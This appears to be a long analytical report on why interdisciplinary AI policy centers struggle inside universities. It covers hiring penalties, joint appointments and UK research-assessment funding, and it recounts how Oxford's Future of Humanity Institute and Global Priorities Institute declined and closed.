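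Among the 1% of researchers with the highest starting scores for interdisciplinarity, half had stopped publishing after about eight years. It took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. Weak work is an unlikely explanation, because papers with no references outside their own discipline were about 18 percentage points more likely to be in the least-cited quarter (11 citations or fewer).

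Timing also mattered. Researchers who began as highly interdisciplinary tended to narrow to one discipline over time, while those who began in one discipline branched out later. This is awkward for policy centers, which mostly hire people soon after the doctorate, on contracts of two to four years, and ask them to work across disciplines immediately. It is safer to get a permanent post before joining a center.

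The study can't show that hiring panels caused the early exits. A biomedical researcher who joins a drug company or a government agency may stop publishing because the new job doesn't require it, and people who like to cross disciplines may be more willing to take such jobs. The top 1% is also a small, extreme group of about 1,500 people. Berkes and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with interdisciplinary researchers falling through the gaps between disciplines.

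Three older studies, each of one factor that a panel weighs, make that reading more plausible. In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), Leahey, Beckman and Stanko examined almost 900 scientists at university research centers and about 32,000 of their articles. Scientists whose work spanned more distant disciplines collected more citations but published fewer papers. This is a disadvantage for someone on a three-year contract, because the panel can see the lower paper count immediately, while the extra citations take years to arrive.

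Grants also matter, both for a center's budget and for a candidate's record. In *Interdisciplinary Research Has Consistently Lower Funding Success* (2016), Bromham, Dinnage and Hua analyzed all 18,476 proposals, funded and rejected, submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's main program for basic research. They measured the distance between the fields each applicant was required to list. Proposals were less likely to be funded the further apart their fields were and the more evenly they were mixed.

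By contrast, Berkes and colleagues cite research in which interdisciplinary scientists eventually won more and larger grants than their peers. Both findings can be true if the people who stay in academia long enough to build a record are unusually good. A long-run advantage does little to help a center whose grant has three years left.

*A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) examined Italy's national qualification, which academics need before a university can appoint them as professors. Committees of professors from a single field decide who qualifies. Candidates who had published across several fields were less likely to qualify than those who had published in one, and the penalty was larger for candidates with stronger records. If the committees had only doubted the quality of interdisciplinary work, a strong record should have reduced the penalty.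 The researchers concluded that committee members were defending the boundaries of their field, and that accomplished outsiders threatened those boundaries more than mediocre ones did.

Menard (2025), in *The systemic marginalisation of long-term casualised researchers in UK higher education*, surveyed 179 people who had spent at least eight years in insecure research jobs, nearly a fifth of them more than 20 years. At the start of their careers, 48% had expected to be lecturers by the time of the survey, but one estimate from about 15 years ago is that only 12% of early-career researchers get a permanent academic post. One respondent changed subject after the doctorate and was about to become ineligible for a fellowship by the time their new publications were strong enough to apply.

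Menard, who is also a long-term researcher on insecure contracts, recruited volunteers through university mailing lists, so the percentages do not describe British researchers in general. Most respondents probably worked in science and medicine. Two findings are still relevant to the teaching barrier. Of the respondents, 94% had taught or supervised students while on research-only contracts, and 41% of those had received no official recognition for their supervision. About half of those who had never applied for a lectureship said they did not want one. Caring responsibilities and other personal circumstances were a major reason, and one respondent had watched friends with lectureships lose their research time to marking and administration. Some center staff may likewise lack permanent posts because the only ones on offer are teaching jobs they would turn down.

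There is also evidence that the shortage of posts does more harm than disciplinary prejudice. In *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK*, half of the early-career researchers surveyed had found a lack of jobs to be a barrier, and 45% had found short-term contracts to be one. Lack of recognition for interdisciplinary work was among the least common complaints, though most of these researchers had probably not yet faced a promotion panel.

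None of these studies looked at AI policy, where the problem could be milder or worse. Philosophers and lawyers who write about AI need no laboratory, so departments can hire them cheaply, and student demand for AI courses gives departments a reason to do so. But they can leave for AI companies that pay far more, so a career penalty that a coastal scientist would tolerate may be enough to make them go. The direction of the effect is consistent enough across the biomedical, Australian and Italian data to take seriously, but its size in AI policy is unknown.

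### Hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute

The closest thing to direct evidence from the field comes from FHI, which had to hire through Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg recalls that its appointment panels included outside faculty members, so some hires had to be people whose work those members would understand. Postdoctoral researchers from elite universities had the best chance. Sandberg adds that this sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups, and advises anyone founding a similar institute to avoid rules about credentials.

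Senior staff were harder to hire. Sandberg called hiring a senior researcher whose home discipline belonged to another faculty "nearly impossible to arrange". Some people from other disciplines did join, including Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who arrived in 2017 to set up the AI governance program. FHI had no trouble with students, and its doctoral scholarships went to people in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Each scholarship holder already had a place in another department, which took responsibility for the degree. To hire a senior engineering researcher, the philosophers would have had to vouch for the quality of work they could not assess.

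That is a fair reason for the faculty to be cautious. Outside panel members also protect a university against a director who wants to hire friends. Sandberg gives only the institute's view, and the faculty has not published its reasons for particular decisions. Still, the account fits the Italian evidence in one respect. Senior candidates, whose records were presumably the strongest, faced the greatest obstacles at FHI.

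The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford saw its short contracts as an advantage. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that staff had to accept temporary jobs, and Sandberg defends the practice. He says that dismissing someone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so the institute could part with a person who turned out to be a poor fit only by using contracts of two or three years. In his view, short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people. They also discouraged applicants who mainly wanted a career and attracted those who cared about the work.

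Sandberg guessed that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of its hires. If the institute applied that rate at every renewal and everyone accepted, then of 100 people who started on two-year contracts, 30 would get a second contract and nine a third. Only those nine would stay beyond four years, when the law on successive contracts begins to matter. Anderljung, who worked at FHI at the time, described the same policy in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session. Posts lasted two years, and the institute could extend them for people who were a good fit if it had the money. Anderljung suggested treating the job as a postdoctoral post and named three former researchers, Owain Evans, Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, who had gone on to do research at organizations outside academia.

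The policy is hard to reconcile with Oxford's guidance on ending fixed-term contracts. A department that wants to dismiss someone for poor performance has to use the same procedure as for permanent staff, even if the contract is about to end. It can let a contract lapse when the work or the money has run out. After 2018 FHI had a large grant that it could not fully spend, so lack of money would often have been a weak reason for letting a contract lapse. Poor fit is not quite the same as poor performance, and the guidance may be more recent than some of FHI's decisions. Still, a new center could not safely copy the policy without checking its own university's rules.

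In reply to Sandberg's defense, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that short contracts exclude mid-career scholars. This is hard to deny. A 28-year-old with a new doctorate would compare two years at FHI with other temporary jobs, and might well find FHI the most interesting. A 45-year-old professor would have to give up a permanent post, and perhaps move a family, for a job with a three-in-ten chance of lasting beyond its first contract. She could instead visit for a year on leave from her university, but a visitor cannot easily build a team.

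Both arguments can be right, because they concern different hires. Short contracts worked well for finding young researchers with unusual interests whom an ordinary department would have overlooked. They work badly for a center that needs a senior lawyer to run a program on liability for AI accidents. They also give most staff little reason to sit on the university's committees or get to know its professors, since people who expect to leave in two years have better uses for their time. FHI could have offered longer contracts to its senior staff and short ones to everyone else, but contract length would not have mattered for a senior person from another discipline if the faculty would not agree to the appointment.

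### One person in two units

Universities usually address the problem with joint appointments, in which a scholar's job is split between two units of the same university, such as a law school and an AI policy center. The department normally holds the tenure line or open-ended post, and the center pays part of the salary. Berkes and colleagues note that American universities often create joint appointments through cluster hires, in which several departments recruit at the same time around a shared theme.

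Both the law school and the center can gain. The law school gets someone to teach technology law for half a salary. The center gets an established scholar it could not appoint by itself, and she can do interdisciplinary work without depending on the next grant. Her permanent post comes before her center role, an order that the biomedical data support.

A joint appointment rarely divides the work as neatly as the salary. In *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research*, a report based largely on experience and case studies, the National Academies (2005) warned that interdisciplinary researchers may have to spend considerable time on teaching, committees and community service outside their home department. The work is hard to divide because some duties cannot be done part-time. A department can halve a professor's teaching, but a professor who attends only half of a hiring committee's meetings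 is of little use to it.

Suppose a full-time law professor works 40 hours a week, with 16 hours for teaching, six for meetings, admissions and other duties, and 18 for research. If she moves to a joint appointment, each unit asks for eight hours of teaching, so her teaching load stays the same. But each unit also expects her at its meetings, seminars and recruitment events, which take six hours per unit. Her research time drops to 12 hours, a loss of a third. The numbers are invented, but any duty that each unit does not cut in half will reduce her research time, and she will have fewer papers when she comes up for promotion.

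Promotion can go wrong in two ways for a scholar hired jointly by a law school and a policy center. If the law school decides alone, its committee may give little credit to reports she wrote for the center with engineers, even if ministers found them useful. If the center also has a say, she has to satisfy two groups with different ideas of good work. A written agreement at the time of hiring, setting out which duties each unit may ask for and which publications count toward promotion, would reduce the risk, but only if later heads of department honor it.

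The department also takes a financial risk. If the law school employs a professor who costs £70,000 a year and the center pays half from a three-year grant, the center contributes £105,000 in all. From the fourth year, the law school has to pay the full £70,000 for as long as the professor stays. A cautious dean will agree only if the school would have wanted to hire her anyway, which depends on the courses it needs to teach. The university can instead put an end date on the academic post, as Cambridge has done with fixed-term assistant professorships. The department then avoids the later cost, but the professor is temporary too.

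## What does national research assessment reward?

A British university can recover part of what a center costs through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the country's research assessment. The REF ran in 2014 and 2021, and the next round ends in 2029. Public funding bodies use the results to allocate about £2 billion a year in core research funding, which universities can spend on overhead that a foundation will not pay. Heads of department therefore have good reason to ask what a center's researchers will add to the department's result.

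### How a grade becomes money

Under REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), which the organizers finalized in November 2026, universities sort their research into 34 subjects, called units of assessment, including philosophy, law and computer science. A panel of experts in each subject grades the submissions. Articles, books and other research outputs make up 55% of the result. Another 25% comes from impact case studies, which describe how research changed something outside academia, such as a law. The remaining 20% depends on the research environment, meaning a unit's strategy, support for staff, doctoral training and research income.

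Panels award up to four stars, where four means world-leading in originality, significance and rigor, and three means internationally excellent. Each submission gets a profile of these ratings instead of a single mark. According to the 2014 REF results, the philosophy panel gave four stars to 40.9% of Oxford's outputs, three to 38%, two to 18.3% and one to 2.8%.

Each part of the United Kingdom then turns the grades into money in its own way. In England the job belongs to Research England, part of the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Its main fund for this purpose holds £1,327 million in 2026–27, according to Research England (2026). The method, which UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* describes, still relies on the 2021 results. Research England puts 60% of the fund toward outputs, 25% toward impact and 15% toward environment.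 Within each of these, a submission earns points:

points = (4 × share of work with four stars + 1 × share with three stars) × full-time staff × cost weight

The cost weight is 1.6 for laboratory subjects, 1.3 for intermediate ones and 1.0 for the rest, which would include philosophy. London universities get slightly more funding. Work rated two stars or lower earns no funding.

A philosophy faculty that submits eight full-time staff to the REF must submit 20 outputs, or 2.5 per full-time post, so each output is 5% of the total. A four-star article earns 4 × 0.05 × 8 = 1.6 points. The value of a point depends on how everyone else did. At an illustrative £5,000 a year per point, the article would bring the university £8,000 a year. A three-star article would bring £2,000, and a two-star policy report would bring nothing. The grades count every year until the next exercise replaces them. Over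 seven years, the gap between the 2014 and 2021 exercises, the four-star article would be worth £56,000.

The REF's final criteria (REF 2029, 2026) repeat the principle that panels regard no format as better than another, and policy analyses are on the list of eligible outputs. But the REF defines research as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". A report on how to inspect an AI model may be useful to ministers mainly because it collects what engineers and lawyers already know. A panel could fairly give it two stars for originality and rigor even if the government adopted every recommendation.

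Universities have to submit by 24 November 2028, before they know what a grade will be worth. Kelly (2016) complained that the funding factors for the 2014 exercise had not been public in advance and that the formula changed dramatically once the results were out. The formula may change again, and Christopher Smith, the government's preferred candidate to lead Research England, told MPs that he expected a simpler one to take over as soon as the 2029 results arrive, according to Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*. Under a new formula, three-star work may stop earning money. Modeling in Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3\* outputs* (2025) suggested that this would give the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities that includes Oxford and Cambridge, about £50 million more a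 year. A department would then have even less use for a report that is good but not outstanding.

### Whose work counts in 2029

The rules for 2029 differ from those of 2021 in several ways that affect centers.

| | REF 2021 | REF 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for outputs, impact and environment | 60%, 25%, 15% | 55%, 25%, 20% |
| Staff numbers | Universities' own staff lists on a census date | Average of 2025–26 and 2026–27, from national staff records |
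| Outputs per person | At least one, with some exceptions | No minimum; more than five needs an explanation |
| Subject of an output | The one its author belonged to | Any that it fits |
| Flag for interdisciplinary outputs | Yes | No |
| Research behind an impact case study | At least two stars | No minimum grade |

The organizers had planned to cut the weight of outputs to 50% and raise that of people and research culture to 25%. They backed away from this plan in December 2025, and politicians and research-intensive universities welcomed the change (Times Higher Education, 2025).

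Staff numbers matter because they multiply every grade. Under REF 2029's *Volume Measure guidance* (2025), people who both teach and do research count if their jobs give them explicit time for independent research. People on research-only contracts, who make up most of a center's staff, count only if they direct their own research instead of mainly carrying out someone else's. Leading a grant, winning a competitive fellowship or running a research group would be evidence of that. In the humanities and social sciences, playing a significant part in designing a project would also be evidence.

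Each university writes its own test within these limits. The University of Sussex's *volume measure flowchart* excludes all research-only staff on its grade 6 and below. At a center with similar rules, the director and a few senior fellows would count, but a new postdoctoral researcher on the director's grant probably would not. The postdoctoral researcher's papers can still go into the submission, which gives the host more work to choose from without increasing the number of outputs it must submit. However, they do not increase the staff number by which the formula multiplies the grades.

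The work of people who have left can count too. REF 2029 (2025) lets a university submit an output if its author worked there at least one-fifth time for 12 continuous months in a job that included research. The output must have appeared while the author worked there, or the author must have done the research there, normally in the two years before it appeared. For books and other long projects the limit is five years. A researcher who leaves Oxford for an AI company and a year later publishes an article from her Oxford research can therefore still add to Oxford's result.

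As an exception, a university may not submit work that appears after its author has left if it made the author compulsorily redundant. This could matter a great deal to centers, since their researchers often leave because a grant has ended, but the January 2026 version of the rule did not define compulsory redundancy. According to *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), the final guidance mostly works out the practical details of earlier decisions about eligibility.

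Two Oxford centers, FHI and GPI, had closed by August 2025, when the first year that counts toward staff numbers began. Under these rules, their posts will not increase Oxford's staff count, but Oxford may submit papers that their researchers published while they worked there, as far back as January 2021.

In the 2029 assessment, a university generally can no longer submit articles that a researcher published before joining it. James Coe, a commentator on higher education policy, expects this to weaken the incentive to hire people for publications that will score well. That might help a center slightly, because a department filling a post just before the deadline has less reason to prefer a candidate with four recent articles in philosophy journals over one who has spent those years writing for regulators.

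### Publishing outside the host's subject

Now suppose three of the faculty's eight submitted staff work at its AI policy center and publish in law reviews, political science journals and machine-learning conferences. The faculty must still submit 20 outputs to the philosophy panel. If none of the three has written anything that counts as philosophy, the other five have to supply all 20, an average of four each instead of 2.5. The faculty could submit a machine-learning paper anyway, but if auditors decided it did not belong in philosophy, they would replace it with an unclassified output.

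This gives the philosophers a reason to push the center's staff toward philosophy journals, whatever the center's funders want. To reduce this pressure, the university can attach the engineer's contract to computer science, if her research mainly belongs there, even though the philosophy faculty employs her. It can also leave her contract in philosophy and send only her papers elsewhere. It can submit one paper to two subjects, whose panels will grade it separately and may give it different grades. A panel can also ask another panel for advice.

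These options help the university more than they help the host. If the law school submits the center's best article on AI liability, the law school's grade rises, while the philosophy department, as host, still runs the center's hiring and provides its offices. The REF determines how much money the university receives, but the university decides how to divide it among departments. A host that gets nothing for a center's best work could reasonably ask why it should keep doing the administration.

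Sending a paper to the right panel does not guarantee that the panel will value it. Innovation studies, which examines how new technologies arise and spread, had this problem before AI policy did. The field draws on several disciplines, and British universities moved many of its centers into business schools or tied them closely to one, so the business panel would judge them. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) compared three of these centers with three leading business schools. It rated each group's publications by the journal's grade on an Association of Business Schools list, and separately by citations to the articles themselves.

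The innovation centers were consistently more interdisciplinary than the business schools. The top-ranked journals covered a narrower range of disciplines than lower-ranked ones, so the business schools did better on journal grades. Citation data did not support their lead. Rafols and colleagues judged that the effect of the journal rankings could cost the innovation centers substantial funding.

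Officially, the panels of the time did not use journal rankings. But Rafols and colleagues cite several studies of the 2008 exercise, the REF's predecessor, in which the ranks of the journals where a department published were by far the strongest predictor of its result. This does not prove that panels judged articles by their journals, since good journals may attract better work. Six units in one field are also a small sample. Even so, university managers had noticed the correlation and were using journal rankings to prepare for the next exercise. A manager who believes that journals predict grades will press researchers to publish in the top ones, whether or not panels consider the rankings. GPI's insistence on top economics journals makes sense in such a system.

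The evidence on whether panels are biased against interdisciplinary research is mixed. Boddington and Coe surveyed 5,505 people about the 1996 exercise, in a study discussed by Rafols and colleagues. They found that 51% of researchers, 68% of department heads and 48% of panel members thought the exercise inhibited interdisciplinary research, while only 24%, 15% and 19%, respectively, thought it promoted such research. Boddington and Coe nevertheless found no evidence of systematic discrimination. Rafols and colleagues reexamined the data and noticed that researchers who spent 30–40% of their time on interdisciplinary work had the highest scores, while those who spent much more had lower ones. A study of 185 physics programs at Dutch universities found no bias by the international panel that evaluated them.

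The 2021 exercise can't settle the matter. Universities could flag outputs as interdisciplinary, but REF 2029 dropped the flag after feedback that it did not accurately identify interdisciplinary research. Any comparison between flagged and unflagged outputs would have the same weakness. In 2029 the panels will identify interdisciplinary outputs themselves for later analysis, and specialist advisers will help them grade, according to Roberts. This might produce better evidence, but not until 2030.

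Roberts notes that the science and engineering panels will use citation data, but only one social science panel will, and the arts and humanities panels, which include philosophy, will not. A high citation count may therefore help a paper on AI safety somewhat in computer science but not in philosophy.

### When influence counts

Impact case studies favor policy centers. In 2029 a submission with fewer than about ten full-time staff needs only one, so a single case study would determine the whole impact grade of the eight-person philosophy faculty. Research England puts less money into impact than into outputs, so each impact point is worth less, about £2,100 if panels grade both equally generously. A four-star case study would earn 4 × 8 = 32 points and still bring in about £67,000 a year, more than eight top articles. Each impact point would be worth somewhat less if panels grade case studies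 more generously than outputs, as they may have done in 2014, when 60% of Oxford philosophy's impact received four stars.

The research behind a case study no longer needs a minimum grade, so a policy report that earned nothing as an output could be the basis for a case study. The faculty would have to show that the report changed something, which is easier for a center with contacts in government than for most philosophers.

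In the 2021 national research assessment, Oxford used the work of FHI, an institute whose staff came from many fields, to support its philosophy submission. The university's case study, *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, is based on research from 2013 to 2020 and lists eight researchers, including Bostrom, Evans, Brundage and Dafoe.

In its philosophy submission, the University of Oxford said that *Superintelligence* had sold over 250,000 copies and that media coverage had brought its ideas to more than 7 million people online. It credited the book and the work of FHI's researchers with changing public understanding of the risks of AI and leading to new policy. Universities write case studies to get good grades, so these claims are likely to be generous. Sales also show how many people a book reached, but not whether a government acted on it.

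Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science made a joint REF 2021 submission with another part of the university, and the submission featured work from both CFI and CSER. The university reported that over half of the submission received four stars, as did 85% of its environment component. The department did not say how much the centers contributed to this result. The REF 2021 database also contains a case study called *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, which is probably CSER's, given its title.

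Centers can also increase a host's income by making its submission larger. Between 2014 and 2021, the share of Oxford's philosophy submission rated four stars fell from 51% to 41%. But the faculty's submission grew from 71.5 to 98.05 full-time-equivalent staff, according to the University of Oxford's *Research Excellence Framework (REF)* page, so its four-star work rose from the equivalent of 36.5 posts to 40.2. FHI's growth may explain part of the increase in staff, though the faculty gives no breakdown. Whether a faculty chooses to include a center's researchers could therefore depend on whether it cares more about its average grade or its income.

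On the same assumptions, a researcher whose outputs, impact and environment all got four stars would bring the university about £33,000 a year, a third of what a post costs in the worked budget. Few submissions do that well. A good REF result can make a host more willing to accept a center's overhead, but it can't replace the center's grant.

A university can also benefit from a center after closing it. Case studies for 2029 can draw on research from as far back as 2008, provided that the impact happened between August 2020 and July 2028. Continuing case studies are welcome, so Oxford could apparently submit FHI's influence on AI policy again, more than four years after closing the institute. The environment grade might discourage a university from letting its centers close, because it reflects how a unit looks after its staff. But a unit may ask to submit fewer outputs in exceptional circumstances,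 and the organizers' examples include the closure of a research center, if it was unforeseen and outside the university's control.

Research England's Policy Support Fund, which gives English universities separate money for policy work, will pay £29 million in 2026–27 and end the following academic year, according to Innovate UK's *Research England confirms university funding changes from 2027-28*. After that, impact case studies will be one of the few ways a university can earn core research funding from its advice to government.

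### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the REF, and no national formula funds universities according to the grades of their publications. Departments compete on reputation instead. U.S. News & World Report, which publishes the best-known rankings of doctoral programs in the humanities and social sciences, bases them on surveys of academics in the same discipline. A political scientist asked to rate another political science department is likely to think of its books and journal articles, and may never have heard of its university's policy center.

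When an American scholar comes up for tenure, the department collects the candidate's publications and letters from senior scholars elsewhere, usually in the same field. A report for a congressional committee may add little to this file. In the United States, then, writing for policymakers puts the individual scholar at a disadvantage, while in England the host department can lose money as well.

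A center whose researchers are not seeking tenure can avoid much of this. If an analyst at CSET writes only for officials, Georgetown loses no government funding and no department has to explain the missing journal articles. But if the analyst's report leads Congress to change a law, Georgetown doesn't receive the kind of payment an English university might get for an impact case study, and CSET has to persuade its donors that the change was worth paying for.

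## Why did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute close?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy had already stopped FHI from hiring by the time the university submitted the institute's AI work to the 2021 research assessment. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which shared FHI's host, main funder and, from 2021, office building, closed fifteen months after FHI. Former FHI staff have written and spoken at length about what went wrong, but they disagree. The university has said very little about FHI, and GPI gave no reason when it closed.

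### Growth on a conditional grant

FHI grew to about 40 staff largely on money from Open Philanthropy. The biggest award, in 2018, was worth up to £13.4 million (about $17 million at the time) over three years. Open Philanthropy meant most of it for recruitment, both for the biosecurity and AI governance teams and for the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt's training program for young researchers. The foundation committed about $12.3 million and made the rest, more than a quarter of the full award, conditional on successful hiring.

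That is a sensible precaution for a funder, but the faculty controlled FHI's recruitment, so FHI lost both the researcher and the money if the faculty was slow.

The condition also makes it hard to say how much FHI left unspent, because some of that money may never have reached Oxford. Sandberg put the unspent amount at "a large part" of the 2018 grant and gave no figure. An anonymous commenter on Sandberg's report wrote that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, but cited only Sandberg's own sentence as evidence.

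Even money that had arrived could be hard to use. Carrick Flynn, a Yale-trained lawyer who helped run FHI's office, once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account within the faculty, after the funder and the university had both approved it. At five minutes per email, that is about 26 hours of work. Staff jokingly made "the Oxford" a unit of effort, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. The episode is good evidence that administration was slow, but it is only weak evidence of hostility, because an Oxford grant passes through several offices even when everyone wants it to succeed.

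The delays also affected the research. In early 2020, FHI researchers set up a COVID-19 forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to produce medium-range global forecasts, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the expansion never happened. According to Asterisk, whose reporter Tom Ough interviewed many former staff, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI wanted to use it to hire outside software engineers.

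### The freeze

The hiring freeze, which shocked the staff, began in late 2020 along with a fundraising freeze. FHI attributed both to the faculty, and Asterisk attributed the hiring freeze to the university. Neither freeze was total. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions, and in April 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million for FHI's early-career programs, to be paid through Oxford, though FHI may have applied before the freeze began. The grant added to FHI's funds for people it mostly could not hire. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, which total about $20.4 million.

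A hiring freeze does far more damage to a center on short contracts than to an ordinary department of permanent professors, which can go three years without hiring and lose only a few people. At FHI, even contracts signed just before the freeze would have ended by late 2023. With two-year contracts and Sandberg's guess of a 30% renewal rate, a staff of 40 would fall to 12 after two years and about four after four years, even if no one decided to close the institute.

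FHI declined unevenly. Its largest team, on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organization. By June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who ran operations and had sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator on loan, who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

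Outside money could relieve some of this. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that supports organizations in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The charity also received £1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for the offices that FHI shared with like-minded organizations. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2024), the charity was affiliated with both FHI and GPI, advised them and sometimes gave them grants. It could pay for offices and administration, but it could not issue Oxford employment contracts. Even in the new building, FHI's staff remained subject to the university's rules, which barred them from using the nap room.

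### Trying to change host or leave

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Asterisk that this was poorly received. The likely reason is that a donor was asking the head of the university to overrule one of its faculties.

In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt resigned. His letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of the institute's allies, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticized his management. The letter then reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Asterisk that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

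Over the next two years, the senior staff considered several ways to save the institute. Bostrom could have kept control of the research and handed management to a chief executive. That might have repaired relations with the faculty, but it would have left the faculty in charge of hiring. FHI could also have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are legally separate from the university and employ their own staff, or moved to the Faculty of Physics. A move to physics would have left FHI with the same central offices, payroll and contract rules. FHI discussed the move with the physicists but got no further. Its staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged the transfer, but Asterisk reports no evidence for this.

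The remaining choice was to leave Oxford, as the AI governance team had done. Staff were reluctant because they valued the connection with the university. Bostrom told Asterisk in 2024 that he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020, when the new rules and restrictions began to accumulate.

Some FHI staff hoped that a donor would rescue the institute. In the summer of 2022, several of them traveled to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations to causes like theirs. His company collapsed a few months later, revealing that he had defrauded his customers. His money might not have saved FHI anyway, since the institute already had more than it was allowed to spend.

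### The 1996 email and the closure

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to an online mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In the email, he used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologized because he had learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to publish the email. The university suspended him while it and the faculty investigated, and for about seven months he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. A former staff member told Asterisk that the university would not discuss the institute's future with the remaining staff, saying this was a matter for the director.

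After the investigation, a representative of the university told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He returned to his duties. That same month, someone registered a company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. According to a commenter on Sandberg's report, its director had worked at FHI and GPI. Bostrom later listed the company as his affiliation.

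In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. One of them, the AI researcher Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed him to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

Oxford has never given a detailed reason. It said in a statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It sent Asterisk the same statement in reply to detailed questions, and Chris Timpson, who had chaired the faculty since 2018, declined to comment. The only specific reason on record is secondhand. Bostrom told Asterisk that the university had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and, when he asked about the email, had said it played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him.

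The dates support Oxford on this point, since the freeze came more than two years before the email became public. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a person whom reviewers had consulted about FHI's position in Oxford before the controversy wrote that relations were by then "already highly dysfunctional". The email could still have made things worse, because it removed the director in the year when FHI most needed someone to negotiate for it, but it can't explain why the institute had already lost most of its staff.

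### Who was at fault?

Most FHI staff blame the faculty. Sandberg wrote of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Flynn said that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a story in the student newspaper Cherwell. Every former staff member who spoke to Asterisk believed that the faculty had designed the freeze and other measures to stifle the institute. Several said that relations got worse after Timpson became chair.

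The faculty certainly restricted FHI, but it is unclear whether it meant to close the institute, because all the testimony about its motives comes from FHI's side. GPI's case also fits this explanation poorly. During FHI's freeze, the same faculty let GPI accept several large grants from Open Philanthropy, which also funded FHI, and GPI made a few hires in AI and psychology. The faculty therefore objected to something about FHI, not to grant-funded institutes, Open Philanthropy's money or research on the far future in general.

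Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI for several years, and dealt with the faculty for four of them, before becoming the first executive director of CSER at Cambridge. In comments on Sandberg's report, he predicted that Bostrom's incompetence in managing FHI's relationship with the faculty would prove the biggest single cause of the closure. He wrote elsewhere that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He believed that he had partly repaired relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School for a time, and that FHI could have fixed its administrative problems at that stage. But he left well before the freeze, so he judged FHI's final years from outside.

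Cotton-Barratt's letter is stronger evidence. He was a senior member of staff during the freeze, and he wrote to Bostrom in the hope of improving the institute, years before there was a closure to explain. He described Bostrom as a poor delegator who did not invest in communicating with staff and who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Other details fit this description. Singh, who was sometimes Bostrom's assistant, knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years, and by all accounts Bostrom spent little time dealing with the faculty.

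Sandberg, who otherwise defends the institute, concedes much of this. He wrote that FHI put too little effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty, and that it made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university. He had reason to leave these admissions out, so they deserve more weight than his complaints about bureaucracy.

FHI staff irritated the university by breaking minor rules. They used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook accounts, traveled without filing risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges. An institute that was careless about small rules would find it harder to get an exception to a big one. But these offenses are a poor reason to stop a research institute from hiring for three years, and if the faculty had more serious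 complaints, it has not made them public.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, described a clash between the faculty, which valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, and FHI, which valued ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom also contrasted their approaches to hiring. He imagined the faculty appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and appointing a replacement when that person retired forty years later, whereas FHI wanted to be able to change its subjects and people quickly.

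Unrestricted money widened this gap, because after 2018 FHI could largely ignore what other academics wanted to read. FHI's defenders reply that its influence brought Oxford prestige, and commenters on Sandberg's report argued about which of the two had benefited more. One pointed out that a philosophy faculty might find FHI's list of notable papers short for 19 years of work. Cotton-Barratt thought that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige early on and would eventually add more to it than it had gained. That may be true, but it would not have helped a head of faculty in 2020. In the online discussion where the reviewers' contact wrote, another person argued that FHI's work had drifted into activism, citing its proposal for a national institute for biological security. Someone else replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial.

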